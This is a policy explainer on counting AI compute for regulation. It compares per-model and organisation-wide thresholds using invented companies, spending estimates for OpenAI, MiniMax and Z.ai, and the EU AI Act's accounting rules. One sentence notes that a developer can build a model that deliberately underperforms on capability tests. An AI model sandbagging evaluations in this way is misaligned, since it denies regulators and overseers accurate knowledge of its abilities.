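# Counting an organisation's total AI research compute as a basis for regulation

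## How compute thresholds work and what they could count

A compute threshold is an amount of calculation, set in law, above which an AI developer takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing a model for dangerous abilities. Compute is the amount of calculation that computer chips do, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Under most thresholds in law, the developer counts the compute used to train each model separately. The alternative is to count all the compute an organisation uses for AI research over a year, including experiments, failed attempts and models it never releases.

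Two hypothetical companies, Solo and Patchwork, each use 10^27 FLOP on AI research in a year. Solo is making one general-purpose model. The training run for the released version takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the rest goes on experiments, abandoned runs and training data. Patchwork is a conglomerate with 500 small projects, such as a fraud filter, a demand forecast and a tool for sorting X-rays, which use 2 × 10^24 FLOP each. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP for a single model would cover neither company, while the same threshold for an organisation's yearly total would cover both. Only Solo is working at the frontier, among the most capable general-purpose models, so the first threshold wrongly misses Solo and the second wrongly includes Patchwork.

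### Where the calculation goes

The word "compute" can refer to the hardware or to the number of operations a task takes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the number of operations to the distance a car travels. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), is then the reading on the speedometer. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work the sum for Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second: a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Real workloads reach only part of a chip's maximum speed, a share known as utilisation, so the general formula is

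FLOP = number of chips × maximum FLOP/s × seconds × utilisation.

At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 50,000 A100s for about half a year.

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the developer's software feeds it large amounts of text and other data and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Alongside these stages, developers run small experiments to try out new methods, run large ones that fail, and generate artificial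 training data.

Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs. One answer takes very little compute, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the total over many users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Laboratories also run models internally, for instance to write training data for the next model, and this inference is part of research.

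People usually define "training compute" narrowly. According to the same article, published estimates tend to cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out the test runs before it and the post-training after it. Heim and Koessler defended the narrow definition in 2024, arguing that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. That defence is much weaker now. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives figures from Kaplan for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same pre-training loss (the measure of error in predicting text) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. We can't tell from these scores how many FLOP the reinforcement learning took, but a count that stops at pre-training leaves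 out later training that adds a good deal of capability.

### Why regulators chose training compute

Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in training and a model's loss. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with more capacity for harm. Heim and Koessler accept that all these links are imprecise and call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Their case for it is mostly practical. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, from the design of the model and the amount of data, and needs the estimate anyway to budget for tens of thousands of chips. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the usage without seeing the data or the design. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model. A high threshold also spares universities and start-ups, since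 the final training run alone cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, at the optimistic 2024 rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed.

From this they conclude that compute should serve almost only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should alert the regulator to a model and oblige the developer to test it, and the test results should then decide which safeguards it needs. They compare this to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which picks out platforms with 45 million monthly users before anyone assesses their harms. Capability tests would track risk more closely than compute does, but they require a model to test, and a developer can deliberately build one that underperforms. The argument is strongest where the duties above the threshold are light, such as sending a notice, because a developer whose harmless model is caught by mistake then has only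 some paperwork to do. The crudeness of compute as a proxy matters much more if the duties include yearly audits.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so any fixed threshold can become outdated. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that improvements in language-model algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that pace had held since October 2023, a capability that required 10^26 FLOP then would require about 5 × 10^24 now. Heim and Koessler note that if regulators lower the threshold to keep up, it will cover more small developers, but if they leave it unchanged, capable models will fall below it.

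### The lines in force

The first such threshold came from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and required developers to report their plans, security measures and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026 according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), uses it to define a frontier model. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, adds that SB 53's strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and that New York and Illinois have matched California's threshold. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers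 reported in November 2026.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", though the developer may try to rebut the presumption. According to *global ai regulation corpus may 2026* (2026), the duties apply from August 2, 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026. As of December 2026, the main thresholds in force are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California.

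Both kinds of error are already visible at 10^26 FLOP. No model had reached that threshold when the White House chose it. Maldonado names Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to do so, and cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But some of the best models fall below it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish's count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to that post that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very largest models to be above the threshold.

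Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* that this is about 100 times below the leading models, and he warns of costs for smaller developers. Going by Anthropic's disclosure, the gap looks much smaller for many frontier models, and restricting the rule to large developers would partly address his concern about cost. A per-model threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also sort the two invented companies correctly, since Solo's final run is above it and every Patchwork project is below. It is the obvious alternative to counting an organisation's total compute, but it works only as long as Solo's final run needs more than 10^25 FLOP.

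### Four things a regulator could add up

Suppose Solo used 3.2 × 10^26 of its remaining 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP on failed runs, tests and data for this model, and the other 6 × 10^26 on general research that may help later models. Suppose also that half of each Patchwork project's compute goes to its final run. The companies then compare as follows.

| What the regulator adds up | Solo (FLOP) | Patchwork (FLOP) |
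|---|---|---|
| The final training run of one model | 8 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| The whole development project behind one model | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^24 |
| The projects behind all of a developer's frontier models | 4 × 10^26 | 0 |
| All research compute of the organisation in a year | 10^27 | 10^27 |

Counting the whole project works well here because a threshold of 10^26 separates the companies cleanly. The compute is hard to attribute, however, because a single experiment may have improved several models or none, and someone has to decide which model its compute counts towards. The EU's rule partly takes this approach by including the compute used to make synthetic data.

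Adding up the training compute of all a developer's frontier models would make a difference for a company that trains five strong models at 8 × 10^25 FLOP each, keeping every one under a 10^26 threshold. Patchwork's total would be zero. But the regulator would first have to know which models are frontier models, which the threshold was supposed to determine.

The organisation-wide count avoids both problems, since nobody has to assign an experiment to a model or rank the models beforehand. Its drawback is that it treats Patchwork the same as Solo. Moving from the largest single run to the yearly total multiplies Solo's figure by 12.5 and Patchwork's by 1,000, which makes the two equal. Exempting only Patchwork therefore requires a second condition rather than a higher threshold, such as a minimum size for the largest run or an exemption for narrow tools.

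Some existing proposals call for organisation-wide records of compute use, though for other purposes. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every workload in chip-hours and label it as research, internal inference or service to customers. They want to slow AI development by moving compute out of research, and the log would show whether companies had done so. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how laboratories allocate their compute, so that the public can follow the pace of development.

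### Operations, money or chips

The regulator needs a unit for whichever of these sums it picks. Operations are the closest unit to what scaling laws describe, but they are also the hardest to check from a company's ordinary records. The count also depends on conventions, such as whether to weight operations by their precision. Many AI chips do about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and the 2023 order counted every operation alike.

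A threshold could count spending on compute, which appears in company accounts. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for half a year. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Spending can grow quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Prices also differ between buyers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) records that Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, while an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's at the end of that year.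 Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google could explain some of the difference, as could growth late in the year, and the memo is a competitor's estimate. Even so, a spending threshold could treat two organisations with similar computing capacity quite differently.

Counting the chips an organisation owns would be the simplest method, but it would be nearly useless for this purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their capacity, so the chips they use would be counted under Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The 2023 order did have a separate reporting duty for large computing clusters, defined by their speed. Counting the chips an organisation uses is better, and outsiders can estimate the number. Epoch AI converts every fleet into equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. It estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 based on its disclosed electrical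 power, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and 1.64 million based on its cloud spending. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. All these figures include both research and service to customers.

At full rated speed, 1.74 million H100s would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a day, and at a third of that speed about 10^26. If a legislator copied the 10^26 threshold from laws about AI models into a law about organisations, OpenAI's 2025 fleet would reach it in roughly a day.

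### Criteria for a good threshold

In March 2025 a California working group on frontier AI asked for comments on its draft report, which judged thresholds by when a regulator can determine the value, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, proposed also considering how closely the measure tracks risk, how well it resists circumvention, how clear it is and how easily it adapts. They agreed with the draft that compute thresholds were, for the time being, preferable to thresholds based on features of the developer. The two lists can be combined into six criteria: fit with risk, measurability in advance, outside verification, resistance to evasion, clarity and durability.

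Both per-model and organisation-wide counts can misjudge risk. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* notes a warning from the trade group Chamber of Progress that a test based on compute cost could label harmless systems as risky and overlook small dangerous ones. Counting an organisation's total compute would not fix this. A per-model count is easier to measure in advance, because a developer plans a large run before starting it, whereas a yearly total is complete only when the year is over. A law could use the previous year's total instead, but it would then reach a fast-growing newcomer late.

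An organisation's total compute is easier to verify than the share used for a particular model, because a cloud company's records show how many chip-hours a customer used but little about which model they were used for. However, research compute excludes compute used to serve customers, and the split between the two depends on the AI company's own labels. Dean and Larsen doubt that logging alone would be reliable if companies had a strong incentive to cheat, but they think additional audit measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

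The ways to evade each kind of count also differ. A developer can evade a per-model count through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or by shifting work from training to inference. If the count covers the whole organisation, the developer may be tempted to move research into an affiliate or to record research compute as compute used to serve customers.

Arnold and Bernardo expect most developers to know whether they are above or below a compute threshold, because compute use varies by orders of magnitude. This is true of each Patchwork project but less so of Solo, which is just under the threshold. An organisation-wide count also raises disputes about what qualifies as AI research. Epoch AI tried to separate frontier work at Google DeepMind and Meta from core business such as advertising recommendations, but could not do so cleanly.

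Thresholds become outdated whether they are set in dollars or in FLOP. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years on machine-learning chips, so a spending threshold permits more compute each year, while a FLOP threshold becomes cheaper to reach. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation, while SB 53, by Maldonado's account, requires only an annual reassessment. Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They note that the final draft of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, provided for no updating beyond an adjustment for inflation.

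## OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai: how much research compute lies outside the final training run

At the invented company Solo, the final run of the released model took 8% of the year's research compute. Real developers seldom publish this share, but Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is close to Solo's figure. OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Only about a tenth of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. A later study found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

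### OpenAI's spending in 2024

The totals come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, which The Information and The New York Times reported on. The documents list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, "amortized" over multiple years. Amortising spreads a cost over several years of accounts, so a $1 billion charge in one year can represent a larger outlay. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and counted $2 billion. It then combined research with training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them.

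The result does not depend heavily on that schedule. If OpenAI's research spending was $1 billion, the research and development total is $4 billion and final training runs make up 12% of it. With a four-year schedule, the total is $7 billion and final training runs make up 7%.

For the final runs, Epoch AI took the models that OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. This window is a quarter later than the spending, since some months pass between training a model and releasing it. The largest of these models was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about its chips than about its operations, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, so it multiplied chips by hours by price. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of those ranges give

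63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

That is about four-fifths of the total cost of final runs, so the "roughly a tenth" figure depends mostly on the estimate for one model. Taking the top of all three ranges would raise GPT-4.5's cost to $1.2 billion and the final runs' share of the research budget to about a quarter. For the other models, Epoch AI started from the number of operations. Its range was 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for the video generator Sora Turbo.

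The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI warns against relying on them completely. Audited accounts offer a partial check. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that research and development expenses were $7.81 billion in 2024. That is enough to include the estimated $5 billion of compute, but research expenses normally include salaries too, so the accounts can't confirm the estimate.

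The estimate also doesn't break down the other $4.5 billion, which covers small experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI trained but never released. The breakdown matters to a regulator because a powerful unreleased model could be stolen or do harm inside the company, while thousands of small tests of a new training method probably pose no direct danger. So although a per-model count of final runs leaves out most of what OpenAI spent on research, we can't conclude that it leaves out most of the risk.

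### The MiniMax and Z.ai filings

MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in early January 2026, and their listing documents disclosed how much they had spent on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs. Neither filing covered all of 2025, so Denain and Wu used the latest four quarters available and again matched the spending to models released a quarter later.

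| Company | Research compute | Spending period | Releases counted | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | Jan–Dec 2024 | Apr 2024–Mar 2025 | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | Jan–Dec 2025 | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | Jul 2024–Jun 2025 | Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | 12.3% | $27 million |

Z.ai spent 50% more than MiniMax on research compute, but its final runs appear to have cost slightly less when each company's total is multiplied by its final-run share. The difference in final-run costs is well within the margin of error, but it shows how the choice between counting all research compute and counting only final runs could decide which of two similar companies a law covers first.

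The gap between OpenAI and the other two companies also depends on which compute is counted. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but 15 times as much on final runs. For Z.ai, the ratios are 23 for research compute and 18 for final runs. A regulator that wanted to cover only OpenAI would therefore have more room to set an organisation-wide threshold than one based on final runs. Spending figures aren't enough to determine whether MiniMax's and Z.ai's models are correspondingly less dangerous.

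Denain and Wu suggest that followers may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share of compute spent on final training runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

### Converting operations into dollars

The filings supplied research spending in money, but Epoch AI's database records the training compute of most models in FLOP. To compare the two, Denain and Wu used the formula

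cost = FLOP ÷ (maximum FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

The expression in brackets is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour. They assumed that both companies used Nvidia's H800, which has the same maximum speed as the H100 (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic) but slower memory and slower connections between chips.

Take a hypothetical pre-training run of 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. One chip performs

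9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600 ≈ 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour.

The run therefore needs about 11.2 million chip-hours, which cost $22.5 million, about three times Heim and Koessler's optimistic figure of $7 million.

Neither utilisation nor price is public, so Denain and Wu used ranges of 15% to 35% for pre-training utilisation and $1.50 to $3 an hour for price. The run costs $12 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $56 million at 15% and $3. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because the model spends much of the time producing attempts, and this inference uses chips less efficiently than training does. If the same 10^25 FLOP were all reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would also cost $56 million at $2 an hour. The study gives a range of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning utilisation in the main text, but 1% to 10% in the appendix. For any model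 with a lot of reinforcement learning, the lower range would make the final run look more expensive and its share of research larger.

To account for these uncertainties, Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each time, they used one price and one utilisation figure for all of a company's models, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. This makes the final range wider than separate draws for each model would, because an error in the price affects every model in the same direction.

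Much of the uncertainty about MiniMax comes from its video generator, Hailuo 02. The company published too little to determine the model's training compute, and the estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Denain and Wu think the median is reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's research compute used for final training runs drops from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This somewhat overstates the drop, because the total still includes MiniMax's research for Hailuo.

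Z.ai's figure includes only the fees it paid to outside compute providers for research, but the company also owns and leases some equipment. Counting any research done on that equipment would raise the total and push the share for final runs below 12.3%. Denain and Wu interpret Z.ai's disclosures as showing that it relied mainly on outside providers, so the correction is probably small.

### Why a share of spending differs from a share of operations

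All three percentages are shares of spending. Research workloads usually have lower utilisation than final runs, since chips sit idle while engineers fix a failed job or set up the next test. A dollar therefore buys fewer operations in experiments than in final training, so the percentages overstate the share of operations that went to experiments. Denain and Wu note this but don't quantify it.

We can roughly correct for differences in utilisation by assuming that final runs achieve 30% and everything else 15%, on the same chips at the same price. OpenAI's share for final runs then rises from 9.6% of spending to about 18% of operations, and MiniMax's from 22.6% to about 37%. For final runs to make up half of all operations, their utilisation would have to be more than nine times that of other research at OpenAI, seven times at Z.ai, and three and a half times at MiniMax. Such gaps seem unlikely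 at OpenAI and Z.ai, but less so at MiniMax, particularly if the true cost of Hailuo 02 is near the top of its range. So the finding that most research compute lies outside final runs is fairly secure for OpenAI and Z.ai even when we count operations, and less so for MiniMax.

The same problem would affect a law that counted an organisation's operations but estimated them from its spending. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation for all work, OpenAI's $5 billion would have bought about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If everything except the final runs had 10% utilisation, the total would be about 10^27 FLOP, less than half as much. A regulator could determine which total was right only from the company's own records of chip utilisation.

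The three companies are also a small and unusual sample. Reporters obtained one company's figures, and the other two disclosed theirs as part of a stock-market listing. All three concentrate on general-purpose models, so their figures are informative about companies like Solo but not about a conglomerate like Patchwork.

### A smaller final run and a larger research budget

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, but its final training run very likely took less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In earlier generations, each whole-number version of GPT used around 100 times the training compute of the one before.

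The reason was post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, then made extra post-training unusually worthwhile. In Epoch AI's round-number illustration, a developer that might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to reach the same performance with $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. These figures are not estimates of what GPT-5 cost, and the saving varies with the test used to measure it.

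OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the spare compute for experiments. Larger models take longer to test, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI therefore put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model.

OpenAI's research budget grew. Epoch AI uses a projection of about $9 billion for research and development compute in 2025, up from $5 billion, and thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. The projection was, if anything, too low. According to the audited accounts Zitron describes, OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $10.59 billion for research and development that year, probably mostly for compute.

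At 25% utilisation, Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chips and training time correspond to between 8 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model was probably above the per-model threshold of 10^26. If GPT-5's final run was below it, the threshold would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one, in a year when OpenAI's research spending nearly doubled and an organisation-wide count would have risen.

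Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, which is a reason to be careful with this example. One estimate had reasoning post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that pace it would soon match pre-training compute, and further growth would then noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. However, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that small final runs at the frontier were more than a brief episode at one company.

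### Compute budgets in 2025 and 2026

The $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 is now a modest sum for a leading laboratory. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on all cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split between research and inference at roughly even. If that split held in 2026, OpenAI's research compute would cost about $25 billion, five times the 2024 figure.

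The even split is uncertain. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in 2025 included the $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion under "cost of revenue", the accounting line for serving customers. Research made up about 64% of those two amounts. Some of the money may have bought things other than compute, and OpenAI also rents from other cloud companies, so neither split is conclusive. But a regulator counting all of OpenAI's research compute for 2025 could arrive at $8 billion from one source and more than $10 billion from the other.

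The explorer also estimates how many chips the five largest frontier laboratories were using at the end of 2025, for research and customers together:

| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
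| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The totals for Google and Meta depend heavily on what counts as part of the organisation. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, perhaps 4 million of them in operation, and that Meta owned 2.3 million. Counting everything the parent company owns would more than double the figure for either company's AI laboratory, mostly by adding cloud customers' work and recommendation systems for advertising and content.

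Anthropic's stock-market filing is the newest source of company figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion in the same months of 2025. Sacra's *Anthropic* uses a November amendment that extended the accounts to September, and reports an expense of $18.8 billion for the first nine months, more than half of it from the third quarter. Part of the increase came from higher prices. Anthropic attributed a lower margin in that quarter mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute at higher rates. A threshold in dollars would count those higher rates as extra research capacity.

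The filing also includes future spending commitments, which could help warn a regulator before a company crosses a threshold. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for compute and infrastructure. The amended filing lists about $895 billion in purchases and leases combined, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic can use the contracted capacity for research or for customers, so these commitments don't provide a firm figure for future research compute.

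Since most of Anthropic's first-half compute bill went to research, it spent at least $4.5 billion on research compute in six months, nearly as much as OpenAI did in all of 2024. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, as before, a final run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million. The final run of a Claude model just under California's threshold would therefore make up at most about 5% of Anthropic's spending on research compute in that half-year. The run could cost more if reinforcement learning made up much of it, or less on newer chips. Anthropic also released several models in 2026, and their final runs together would make up a larger share, but a per-model threshold applies to each one separately.

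## The European Union's rule for adding up a model's compute

Under the EU AI Act, developers count the compute used for a model's final training run and for some of the work that went into preparing the model, such as generating artificial, or "synthetic", training data. This brings the total closer to what the developer actually used, but each additional activity that a law includes makes it harder to attribute work to particular models.

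### Work the Commission counts and work it leaves out

Article 51 of the Act applies the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. Under Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, this includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They sort the main activities as follows.

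| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer rejects | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights (adjustable numbers) go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
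| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score the new model's attempts | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |

The rule counts compute spent on rejected samples but not on failed experiments, though the difference between the two can be small. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten, but if the developer deletes the whole batch as useless, none of it counts. The Commission excludes such work because it improves the model only through lessons that people learn from it. The same reasoning would exclude a failed training run, but if the developer restarts from weights saved partway through, the compute up to that point counts.

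So the EU's rule counts some compute beyond the final training run, but not the experiments that take up most of a laboratory's research budget. It is also looser for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a "provider", with legal duties of its own, only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company could use 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, nearly twice the systemic-risk threshold, without becoming a provider. An organisation-wide count would include all of that compute.

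The EU has amended the Act since the guidelines came out. A regulation of May 2026 dealt with problems such as missing technical standards and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Separately, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the compute threshold and that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

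### Where three accounting proposals draw the boundary

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large technology companies, published a brief on measuring training compute in May 2024. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, summarise its advice as counting only end-to-end training and leaving out "discarded branches", versions the developer tried and dropped. They think this would let developers move much of their work into exempt categories. They propose counting all the technical resources a project uses, including those for dataset creation, teacher models and discarded branches. They exempt open resources that a developer gets free from others, partly because nobody can reliably trace the compute used to make them.

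The Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study by four outside experts, whose views are their own. They would count a computation if it directly changes the final model's weights, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their example of the second condition is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from it took about 10^11, so a count without the self-play would miss more than 99% of the compute. They would count the moves because they were useful mainly to that version of the program. They would leave out ordinary synthetic text because it could train any model, although they acknowledge that recital 111 names it. They would also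 leave out discarded branches, which they consider a contribution to the field in general.

The Commission and its outside experts also disagree about how to count compute for combined models. Suppose a developer merges ten existing models of 10^25 FLOP each into a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts for each input. The Commission would add up all ten, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for 10^25 FLOP, because combining models doesn't add up their abilities. They concede that developers could use this rule to hide compute, though they had seen no evidence of it.

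We can see how much these choices matter by applying them to the invented company Solo. Solo used 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP on its model outside the final run. Suppose 6 × 10^25 of that went to private synthetic data, 3 × 10^25 to tests for dangerous abilities, and the remaining 2.3 × 10^26 to failed runs and experiments.

| What the count includes | Whose position | Solo's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Final run only | Frontier Model Forum; Erben and colleagues | 8 × 10^25 |
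| Final run and private synthetic data | European Commission | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| The above, plus failed runs and experiments for this model | Casper and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| The above, plus Solo's general research | Casper and colleagues, read broadly | 9.7 × 10^26 |
| All research compute in the year | Organisation-wide count | 10^27 |

At a threshold of 10^26, the Commission's way of counting covers Solo, but the two narrow ones don't. Including general research adds the most to the total. Casper and colleagues call it a grey area whether basic research counts when its results go into a later model, and they would rely on itemised, auditable reports to keep developers honest. With general research included, the per-model count is nearly a count of the whole organisation, because the total for Solo's model is 97% of all the compute Solo used that year. The remaining 3% is safety testing,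 which Casper and colleagues would exempt.

For a company with several models, the broad reading is worse than an organisation-wide count. The company would either count the same research compute towards every model, so that the totals would add up to more compute than it had used, or invent a way to divide it between them. Casper and colleagues note that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead, though for a different reason, which is to avoid putting near-identical models through the same checks twice.

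None of these per-model counts covers Patchwork, the invented conglomerate, because its projects are all too small. Most of them would also be exempt because the EU's rules cover only general-purpose models. A model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. But the European Commission gives the example of a speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP, which meets both criteria and still isn't general-purpose if transcribing is all it does well. Patchwork's fraud filter would be exempt for the same reason. A law with an organisation-wide count could use this test to leave out narrow projects, although in Patchwork's case someone would have to apply it to 500 projects.

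### Measuring by chips and by model size

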